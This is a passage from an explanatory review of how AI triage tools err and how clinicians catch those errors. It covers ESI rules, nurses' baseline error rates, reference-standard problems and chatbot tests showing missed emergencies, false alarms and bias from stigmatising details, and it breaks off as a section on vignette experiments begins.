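# How clinicians detect and handle AI errors in medical triage, compared with other settings

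## Triage, the AI tools used in it, and what counts as an error

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at the emergency department, call-takers do it on emergency lines, and medical teams do it wherever there are more sick or injured people than beds. Triage decisions are made early, with little information, and determine who waits. Machine-learning software now advises some of the people who make them. This software is decision support, meaning it offers recommendations and a clinician makes the final decision.

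That arrangement assumes the clinician will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers use experiments and hospital records to study whether clinicians do, how they respond, and whether, as some suspect, people treat an AI's advice differently when a life may depend on it. Before researchers can measure any of this, they have to define a wrong triage decision, which is harder than it sounds.

### One patient at the desk

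In an invented but ordinary case, a 68-year-old woman walks into an American emergency department one evening and says she has felt sick and exhausted since the morning. The triage nurse looks at her colour, notices whether she can finish a sentence, learns that she takes insulin, and measures a heart rate of 104, a breathing rate of 18 and an oxygen saturation of 95%. The nurse has no blood results or scan yet.

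Triage nurses have a few minutes to assess each patient and are often interrupted. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (2024) followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and found that triage took 2.38 minutes on average and never more than five. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018) observed 118 triage interviews for *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department* and found interruptions in 57% of them, most often by other nurses. The triage nurse stopped the assessment to deal with the interrupter two-thirds of the time.

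Out of this has to come an acuity level, the urgency category that travels with the patient. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Its current rules stand in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), and they take the nurse through four decision points in a fixed order:

- A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as assisted breathing or defibrillation? If so, level 1.
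- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Blood tests count once however many there are, as does intravenous fluid; tablets and a physical examination do not count. None means level 5, one means level 4, two or more means level 3.
- D. Are the vital signs high-risk? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

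The woman does not need resuscitating. She will need blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), which count as two resources and put her at level 3 unless something else raises her priority. Because of her heart rate, the nurse must reconsider that level but doesn't have to change it. Point B is the hard part because heart attacks can cause nausea, fatigue or weakness without chest pain, and the handbook specifically cautions about this in women. A nurse who has that caution in mind might assign level 2, while one just back from an interruption might assign level 3. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses' accuracy at point B to be about 43%.

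A difference of one triage level can greatly change what happens to a patient next. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for American emergency physicians, staff see high-acuity patients within minutes and often send low-acuity patients through a separate, quick route. Level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70% of all patients, face a long and uncertain wait.

Other countries use other scales, such as the Manchester Triage System and the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which tie each category to a time within which a doctor should see the patient. The ESI sets no such limit. Categories on different scales are also not interchangeable. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 12.4% on the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% on the Manchester system and 0.8% on the ESI. An AI's error rate on one scale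 is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

### What the tools put in front of the clinician

Three kinds of AI tool are used in triage. The most established is the risk model, which uses vital signs and records. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three American departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems to estimate the probability of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission.

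Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and some plain-language reasons for it. The software derives those reasons from Shapley values, a method of dividing up a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The nurse is free to assign a different level, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. (TriageGO, a commercial model of this type, is in daily use in some American hospitals.)

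Most of the published evidence on risk models doesn't cover how nurses use them. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched eleven years of literature and found eight studies that met their criteria. Most were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran models on data that departments had already collected. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.96, so it had a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. That is excellent, but it doesn't show where a hospital should set the cut-off or what a nurse does when she disagrees with the model.

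Emergency call-takers can't measure a patient's vital signs and have to rely on what they hear. AI systems for this setting search the call audio for patterns typical of a particular emergency, which for the Copenhagen system is cardiac arrest. The call-taker sees either an alert or nothing, so the absence of an alert is also information and can be misleading.

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. Given a triage note, such a model can return a triage level and a paragraph of reasoning. It can also question the patient directly and give the clinician a summary, or advise the patient with no clinician present. Unlike the risk model's Shapley values, which are calculated from the inputs, a language model's explanation is more generated text, and it may read just as well when the level is wrong. Some patient-facing tools don't use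 language models. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026) concerns an app built on the Manchester system, whose errors varied with the user's age. The app gave too urgent a category to 55.2% of users aged 18 to 39, while too low a category was most common among users aged 60 and over, at 11.5%.

### How often nurses get it wrong unaided

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than their condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The patient bears the harm of under-triage, while over-triage mostly harms other patients, who wait behind someone who could have waited.

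Judging triage AI requires a human baseline. The largest comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. A group of emergency physicians and nurses first agreed on what would count as an error in the electronic record. For instance, a level 3 patient who later received a critical intervention counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. By these definitions, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

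Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients with high-acuity needs, so triage missed the sickest patients more often than the 3.3% suggests. This 65.9% is the sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients whom a person or tool identifies as urgent. Specificity, the share of non-urgent patients correctly left unflagged, was 83.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, and it matters most to people who receive alerts.

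Positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare the emergency is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 arrivals are critically ill, and a tool has the same sensitivity and specificity as these nurses. It flags 33 of the 50 and about 158 of the other 950, so roughly 17% of its flags are true. If only 10 in 1,000 are critically ill, about 4% of its flags are true. A nurse who has learned that most flags are false can reasonably doubt the next one, even when it is right.

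Nurses' errors also varied between patient groups. Sax and colleagues found that the risk of under-triage was 30% higher in patients on insulin or a related class of diabetes drug, and 18.5% higher in Black patients than in White patients. However, they judged the error clinically meaningful in only about a third of under-triaged visits, or roughly 1.1% of all visits.

In a later study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) estimated that nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order, 17.6 minutes longer for an order of heart-slowing medication and about an hour longer to leave the department. For bleeding around the brain, the order for blood-pressure medication came 33.3 minutes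 later, but the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, a delay the researchers doubt is clinically meaningful. For major heart attacks there was practically no delay. These hospitals have a standing protocol under which triage nurses obtain a rapid ECG, and that protocol seems to have mattered more than the triage level. A wrong level, whether from a nurse or an AI tool, does less damage where the next step doesn't depend on it.

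Newer figures for children are worse. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) examined 74,564 behavioural health visits and classed 34.4% as appropriately triaged, 57.1% as over-triaged and 8.5% as under-triaged. An AI tool could beat some of these figures without being very good. But a tool that is more accurate than the average nurse can still be wrong about patients the nurse would have triaged correctly, and its advice does harm in those cases.

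### Four things that can happen to a recommendation

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision, with the AI's help or without needing it | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Error of commission, often through automation bias | The clinician has caught the error |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, adopt a definition under which it produces two kinds of error: acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the system gave no prompt (omission). A call-taker makes an error of omission if, for example, they would have suspected cardiac arrest on their own but take the lack of an alert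 as reassurance. Errors of omission belong in the lower left cell of the table if the lack of a prompt counts as a recommendation to do nothing.

Automation bias is more likely when workload is high, tasks are complex, time is short, or users trust the system. Most of these conditions are present on every triage shift. Holm and colleagues describe a hypothetical junior emergency doctor whose department tells her to use a chest-pain system that she believes is better than the average cardiologist. The system gives one diagnosis a 76% likelihood and the history fits, so she starts treatment, but the patient has a different condition for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues compare overruling such a system to overruling a senior colleague on the phone. The case takes place a step after triage, but it shows why accepting bad advice need not be laziness. Following a diagnosis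 with a 76% likelihood is sensible, even though it will be wrong about one time in four.

Automation bias is hard to measure from the table alone. If the AI recommends level 3 for a patient who needs level 2 and the nurse assigns 3, she may have followed the AI, which is automation bias, or she may have been about to assign 3 anyway. To tell these apart, a study needs the nurse's judgement before the advice, or a comparable group of nurses who never saw it. With a first judgement, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first judgement and the advice. A nurse who starts at 2, sees a recommendation of 4 and settles on 3 has moved one level out of two, a weight of 0.5. She has only partly followed the advice, but if 2 was correct, the AI has still made her decision worse.

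Under-reliance, the rejection or neglect of correct advice, gets less attention than automation bias but can do as much harm. Its effect can be calculated by simplifying triage to two choices, urgent or not, and judging the clinician and the AI as a human-AI team by their joint result. If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and the clinician accepts correct advice at rate *a* and rejects wrong advice at rate *r*, the team is right in *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* of cases. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a clinician who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. Catching half of the AI's errors raises this to 95%, but rejecting one in eighteen of its correct recommendations as well brings it back to 90%. This calculation counts all errors equally, whereas a triage department may be quite willing to accept several over-triaged patients in order to catch one heart attack. On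 a real five-level scale, a nurse can also reject a wrong level and replace it with another wrong one.

### Who says which level was correct

All of this assumes there is an answer key, which researchers call a reference standard. The two main ways of making one can produce conflicting answers.

The older method is to ask experts to read the case and choose the triage level. Sax and colleagues cite a systematic review in which over 75% of studies of triage accuracy relied on expert opinion. Experts can consider everything a good nurse would, including pain and distress. They do not always agree, though the disagreement can be small. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* (2025) reports on a study of 500 patients that used a scale of only three levels. Measured against emergency doctors, triage nurses over-triaged 6.4% and under-triaged about 3% of the patients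 in each of the two more urgent categories. Worse, experts may make the same mistakes as the people they are assessing. If nurses tend to miss heart attacks in women, a panel of nurses may miss them too and mark the error as correct.

The alternative is to judge the triage decision by what happened to the patient. This method can be applied to millions of visits and can reveal errors that a whole profession misses, but the triage nurse did not know the outcome and sometimes could not have known it. In the Californian data, the most common medication behind one large group of under-triage labels was concentrated glucose, given for low blood sugar. Some of those patients may well have been stable on arrival and worsened in the waiting room, and Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully account for deterioration after triage.

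Good care can also make a patient's outcome a poor guide to how urgent the case was at first. A patient who arrives unresponsive from low blood sugar is a level 1 but may be treated and go home the same day. The handbook's rule for such cases is that "disposition does not equal initial acuity". Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting death from pneumonia that classed patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care and the treatment there improved their chances. A triage model that learns from outcomes can make the same mistake.

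Outcome labels look least reliable for over-triage. When two physicians checked 50 records by hand for the 2025 study, they agreed with the algorithm on more than 95% of the visits it had labeled correct or under-triaged, but on fewer than half of those it had labeled over-triaged. Many of the disputed patients had been so obviously ill that they went straight through the department to definitive treatment, so its records showed no critical intervention. The 28.9% over-triage figure from 2023 is based on similar definitions. It comes from a far more ordinary mix of patients, so the problem may be much smaller there, but I would trust that figure less than the under-triage one.

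When triage is judged by patient outcomes, the error rate depends on which outcome is used. In the study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, the researchers counted a triage level as correct if it matched where the patient ended up, either in intensive or coronary care or in an ordinary ward or at home. By that standard, the ESI was wrong for 66.8% of patients, nearly always through over-triage. But the ESI's rules assign level 2 to chest pain that might be a heart attack, and almost half of these patients went home, so nurses who followed the rules would have been recorded as making errors. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026) states the objection directly: "triage is not intended to predict patient outcomes". Definitions also affect the error rates reported for AI tools. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage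 tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and the reviewers suggest that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition, limited to harm.

The same override can therefore count as a caught error in one study and as under-reliance in another. A risk model of the kind Levin and colleagues describe estimates the chance of intensive care, surgery or admission, whereas a nurse applying the ESI judges whether the patient might deteriorate and what she will need. If the model recommends level 3 for the woman with nausea and the nurse assigns level 2, an expert panel may well agree with the nurse. But if the woman's ECG and blood tests are normal and she goes home, a study that measures outcomes may count the model as correct. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting errors that are plainly unsafe by both standards,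 but such errors are probably easier to notice than the ones nurses meet at the triage desk.

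## How triage AI fails when it is tested without a clinician

Researchers can test triage software without a clinician by giving it recorded or invented cases and comparing the urgency levels it returns with a reference standard. This shows which errors a triage nurse might encounter, but not whether a clinician would catch them. Some errors would be obvious to anyone standing beside the patient, while others look the same as good advice.

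Several of these tests use real patients at triage, in Istanbul, Hong Kong, Riyadh and the United States. Others use invented cases, often written for chatbots that patients consult on their own. The best-known result comes from a test of one such chatbot.

### Emergencies that do not look like emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot service for people with health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later. The tool advises patients with no nurse to overrule it, so its error rate provides little direct evidence about software made for a triage desk, but the way it went wrong is more useful.

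The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, for a total of 960 interactions, varying the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether there was a remark about how serious the symptoms were, and whether there was an obstacle such as poor insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the answers using published guidelines, accepting a single level for half of the versions and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

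Four of the 60 versions were unambiguous emergencies. In 33 of its 64 responses to them (51.6%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. However, the four versions covered only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The man with asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

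The man with asthma, described in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has used his rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. He can blow out air at only 62% of his personal best, and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised. Breathing hard normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring. The chatbot's explanations described the carbon dioxide as an early warning but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences and was not straining his neck muscles to breathe. In the ketoacidosis case, the explanations often named the condition correctly but still advised waiting.

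Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that the chatbot did well when a single striking sign showed how urgent the case was, and badly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. They also suspect that its answers tended towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because training data contain few extreme cases. That fits the overall pattern, in which accuracy was highest for the two intermediate levels, but it doesn't explain the perfect score on textbook emergencies, which are also extreme cases.

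A nurse beside the man with asthma could give another dose of the inhaler, repeat the breathing test and watch whether he tires. She could also closely read the chatbot's explanation, which contains the warning sign. But at first glance he would look as well as the chatbot said, because he speaks in full sentences and his neck is relaxed, which are the signs it cited. Ketoacidosis is even harder to see, because a young man who is alert and sipping water looks fairly well until someone tests his blood. The chatbot made no errors on the textbook emergencies, which a nurse is least likely to miss without it.

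Psychiatric cases show a similar weakness at a much lower rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented cases. They under-triaged the patient in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%. Their explanations often described severe deterioration but recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. When asked to rate their confidence, the chatbots gave "high" for 95.6% of all answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so the rating would not have helped a nurse decide which advice to double-check.

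### Objections to the 52% figure

Ramaswamy and colleagues' result drew criticism before and after publication. In the published peer review, one reviewer wrote that the prompts did not resemble what patients write, and that making a chatbot choose one letter might hide the hedged advice it would normally give. After the first revision, the same reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and added that the figure of 960 overstated the size of the test because varying race, sex and so on had hardly changed the answers.

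The researchers listed the forced choice as a limitation and called their study a stress test. They argued that tidy, complete cases should be easier than real messages, so performance in real use was unlikely to be better. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continuously updates it.

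Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about the forced letter. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times with a choice of letters and 25 times without. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in prose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 with letters and all 25 times without. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats.

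The second experiment gave the opposite result to the first, which had seemed to favour the chatbots. The researchers ran the original 60 versions through six models, most of them released after the ChatGPT Health test. With the original prompt, 17% of responses to the four emergency versions under-triaged the patient. The rate was 21% when the researchers rewrote the case in a patient's voice but still required a letter as the answer, and 50% when the models could answer the rewritten case in prose.

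All the prose answers scored as under-triage had advised same-day care. The scale has no same-day level, so the scoring put them under "24 to 48 hours". 60% of the prose answers to the emergency cases made the next step depend on something the patient was to check or report.

The 17% isn't directly comparable with the 51.6% either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic form of each case, without the 16 variations, and ChatGPT Health had made one error on those four basic cases. They did not test ChatGPT Health themselves, so the lower figure doesn't show that the product has improved. The asthma problem still recurred. With the original prompt, all eight errors on emergencies concerned the man with asthma in the version without test results.

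These findings don't support a single miss rate. The format effect matters for hospital tools because software that displays only a triage level leaves out conditional advice ("go now if your breathing gets worse") that might have prompted a nurse to check.

### False alarms

Most errors in these tests overestimate urgency. ChatGPT Health did so in 64.8% of its responses to patients who could have stayed at home, usually by one level, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The remaining 23 were the missed emergencies, so the chatbots never under-triaged a less serious case.

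A tool that leans towards labelling cases as emergencies can score well on a test that contains many of them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six models on 50 invented cases, 25 of which needed the emergency department immediately. A program that always answered "emergency" would have caught all 25 and scored 50%. Emergencies make up a much smaller share of cases in real departments, so the same program would produce mostly false alarms there.

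*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared two chatbots with triage nurses on 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital. The correct Emergency Severity Index level was the one a paediatric specialist assigned after seeing the child. No child was at level 1, so the critical patients were the 129 at level 2.

| | Correct level | Critical children caught | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
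|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 37.2% | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 82.9% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 97.7% | 36.3% | 16.6% |

xAI's Grok 3 caught 126 of the 129 critical children, but its positive predictive value was 37.2%, so it must have flagged about 340 children as critical. It also under-triaged one child in six, mostly in less urgent categories, so its errors were not all on the side of caution. ChatGPT 4o had a better balance. The figures make both chatbots look slightly better than they are, because the researchers excluded cases in which a chatbot gave an unclear answer or more than one level.

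A false alarm is probably the easiest error for a nurse to notice. A child with a sore throat who is chatting and drinking juice does not look like a level 2 patient. But she can't tell which of the flagged children who look well will be worse in an hour, so she can't safely discard the false alarms. She also can't see the harm from a false alarm in the patient in front of her, because it falls on people in the waiting room.

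Risk models face the same trade-off. In a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency departments and found an area under the curve of 0.874 for critical illness or deterioration. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. In four studies that compared a model with conventional triage on the same patients, the model's area was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

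Ashour then modelled how better ranking might affect 10,000 visits, using assumed rates of illness and assumed cut-offs. In this scenario, there were 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four false escalations for each extra case caught. Other pairings give about one to ten. Many departments would accept even ten, but nobody has observed any of these ratios, and the scenario assumes that staff act on what the model flags.

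### Missing and wrong inputs

The software works from what someone typed. In the Istanbul study, the chatbots received the child's age, sex, complaint and its duration, any chronic diseases, and vital signs. The message had no field for the child's colour, whether a baby was limp, or a parent's insistence that something was wrong. The specialists who set the correct triage level had looked at the child, so some of the AI errors counted in that study may be due to missing information.

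In the ChatGPT Health test, adding vital signs and test results raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, nearly all of it by preventing needless escalation. For a patient with a sore throat and mild fever, the chatbot chose too urgent a level in 13 of 16 responses when given only his symptoms, but in none when the message included a negative test for bacterial infection. The added findings did not help with emergencies, where under-triage was 46.9% without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ketoacidosis case, the chatbot made no errors with symptoms alone but erred in 5 of 16 responses when it also had laboratory values, some of which were only mildly abnormal. Its explanations cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

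A 2026 study in *Science* tested how well an AI model diagnoses patients from the limited data available at the start of an emergency visit. According to Arab48's news report *دراسة* (2026), the model and two physicians received the same electronic records for 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The records typically contained vital signs, demographic details and a nurse's short note on why the patient had come. The model reached the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, a difference of about nine patients. With more information, the model reached 82% and the physicians between 70% and 79%.

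The researchers measured diagnosis, not acuity, but some readers of accurate headlines such as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) took the finding as a result about triage. The ketoacidosis case shows that software can get the diagnosis right and the acuity wrong. The physicians in the study also worked from the record alone, without seeing the patient as a clinician at the bedside would. The OpenAI model was already old when the paper appeared, so its scores may understate what current models can do. Peter Brodeur, one of the researchers, cautioned that a model can get the initial diagnosis right and still propose unnecessary tests that put patients at risk.

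*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when triage data were missing or came from a different distribution. But a model that performs well on average may still not alert the user when a particular record lacks important information.

The nurse has an advantage here because she can compare the patient with the data entry. If the screen shows a breathing rate of 18 and the child is panting, the number is wrong and the advice may be too. She also knows which questions she did not have time to ask. But she can't correct for a fact nobody has mentioned, such as a blood thinner the patient forgot to list, and the recommendation will look just as complete without it.

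### Details that should not matter

The failures so far concern medical facts, but software can also respond to details that carry little or no information about how sick someone is now. In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published a large test of this in *npj Digital Medicine*, titled *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team used records from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three openly available language models which of the two should have priority.

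In well over half of the comparisons with neutral records, each of the three models chose the patient who deteriorated. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again. Alexander (2026) reports results from 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it made choices somewhat worse with every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies turned the model away in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results among many combinations, and Alexander notes that they varied a lot by model.

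Stigmatising descriptions also did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The whole gap cannot be attributed to tone alone, because the paired phrases differed in meaning. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, whereas its stigmatising counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A triage nurse would want to know about drug use that day, and it is, if anything, a reason for more concern. A model that gives such a patient lower priority is therefore making a worse error than if it were only reacting to rude language.

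Findings on race are mixed. Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 14.3% of responses for White patients and 17.0% for Black patients, but with so few errors the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in one direction to 14 in the other. Lee and colleagues report bias by sex and race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested for bias indirectly, using 32 details about patients, each worded positively and negatively, and also found discriminatory effects. The studies used different models and tasks, and a hospital could not infer from any of them how its own tool behaves.

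Adding a medical detail to a message can change the AI's response unpredictably. When a 27-year-old in the ChatGPT Health test described suicidal thoughts, the service displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the same message also included normal blood results, the banner never appeared. In another scenario, the blood results made the banner appear more often, so users could not have learned a rule for when to expect it.

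These effects are harder to notice at the bedside than a wrong breathing rate. A nurse may notice "17 visits in the past 12 months" in the record, but she receives one recommendation and never sees what the software would have advised without that line. Jarrett and colleagues could detect the effect only because they ran each pair twice. A nurse who suspects it could examine the patient as if the label were absent, but the label may have influenced her too. Learning how clinicians respond to biased advice requires experiments that give them such advice.

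### A remark from a friend

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on early information. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it by adding remarks to half of the messages. Some were reassuring, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, and others raised a false alarm. In cases where the physicians had accepted two triage levels, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses to messages without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 responses to messages with one (13.3%).

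The effect is statistically robust, with an odds ratio of 11.7, but its consequences in this test were modest. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had called acceptable. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, the remarks had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly lower with them (13.4%) than without them (17.9%).

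Newer models can also fail to recommend emergency care. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variations of each symptom-only case, asthma and ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma variations and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variations, and its answers were especially unstable when the message contained a remark.

A triage nurse who hears a patient's husband say that his wife is always like this can recognise the remark as an opinion, leave it out of the note, or ask the software again without it. If she includes the remark and doesn't repeat the query without it, she can't tell whether it changed the recommendation. It may also have swayed her own judgement in the same direction.

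### A new hospital

A model that works in one emergency department may fail in the next, where patients, record-keeping and triage rules differ. In Ashour's review, the pooled area under the curve was 0.874, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922 (the 95% prediction interval). Ashour also found few tests on data from outside the hospital that developed the model, and poor reporting of calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% become critically ill.

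*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) measured how much local knowledge affects AI triage. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose language model, was given the notes of 236 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. Senior triage nurses set the correct levels. From the notes alone, the model was right 54.2% of the time and over-triaged 28.8% of patients. When it could also look up the Hong Kong triage guideline and similar patients from 3,000 other visits to the same hospital, accuracy rose to 80.2% and over-triage fell to 12.7%. Under-triage was low both without this information (1.7%) and with it (1.3%).

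Nurses would soon notice a tool that over-triaged more than one patient in four, but they would be much slower to notice a rise in under-triage. At an under-triage rate of 1.7%, a nurse would see one such patient in about 60, and that patient is often in someone else's care by the time they deteriorate. A hospital can find these errors only by checking the tool's recommendations against later records, which no nurse can do during a shift.

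### Errors that the nurse and the AI share

Clinicians are paired with AI tools in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on how often they miss the same patients. Suppose that a nurse misses 10% of urgent patients, an AI tool also misses 10%, and any patient flagged by either is treated as urgent. If their errors are independent, the tool misses 10% of the patients the nurse misses, so only 1% of urgent patients go undetected. If the tool misses 40% of the patients the nurse misses, 4% of urgent patients go undetected. If it misses exactly the same patients as the nurse, the figure stays at 10% and the tool adds no benefit.

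Independent errors also mean that more patients get a false alarm. If the nurse and the tool each raise a false alarm for 10% of non-urgent patients, independently of each other, 19% of those patients will trigger at least one. The example also assumes that the nurse acts on the tool's alarm when she disagrees with it, which she may not.

The nurse's errors and the tool's are unlikely to be independent, because the tool usually reads what the nurse wrote. If the nurse doesn't ask the 68-year-old woman with nausea and exhaustion about diabetes, the note won't mention insulin, and the tool will assess her as if she didn't have diabetes. If the nurse suspects a stomach upset and writes "vomiting bug?", the tool receives her theory along with the facts and returns a low urgency level, which looks to her like a second opinion. The remarks and labels that sway language models also sway people,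 so the nurse and the tool can both be misled even when the note is complete.

A test can hide this problem. Wong and Wong's model used only what the triage nurse had entered, and so did the senior nurses who set the correct levels. If the triage nurse had missed a sign, it would have been missing from the information both used, and the model's answer could still have counted as correct. The visits that the model looked up were stored with their triage categories, so a local habit of underrating some complaint could also have affected its advice.

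Patient outcomes partly solve this problem. In a second analysis, Wong and Wong identified 130 patients whose illness had turned out to be serious. The nurses failed to recognise 13 of them as high-risk, and the model with local knowledge failed to recognise six. These totals don't show how many patients both missed, so the two together could have missed anywhere from none to six.

Agreement between clinician and AI is weak evidence that both are right. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with triage doctors in Riyadh and found that they chose the same level for 85.6% of 138 patients. A consultant who did not know either answer decided the 21 disputed cases, matching the doctor in 13 and ChatGPT in nine. Those matches add up to 22, so at least one count is wrong. The more serious limitation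 is that the consultant reviewed only the disputes. If the doctor and ChatGPT had both given a dangerously ill patient too low a priority, the study would have recorded it as agreement.

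## Written-case experiments on wrong advice

Written-case experiments, also called vignette studies, let researchers choose which advice is wrong and find out what clinicians would have decided without it. Clinicians read about a patient, see the advice, and record a decision. Some researchers ask for a decision both before and after the advice. Others randomly assign clinicians to different kinds of advice, or to none, and compare the groups.

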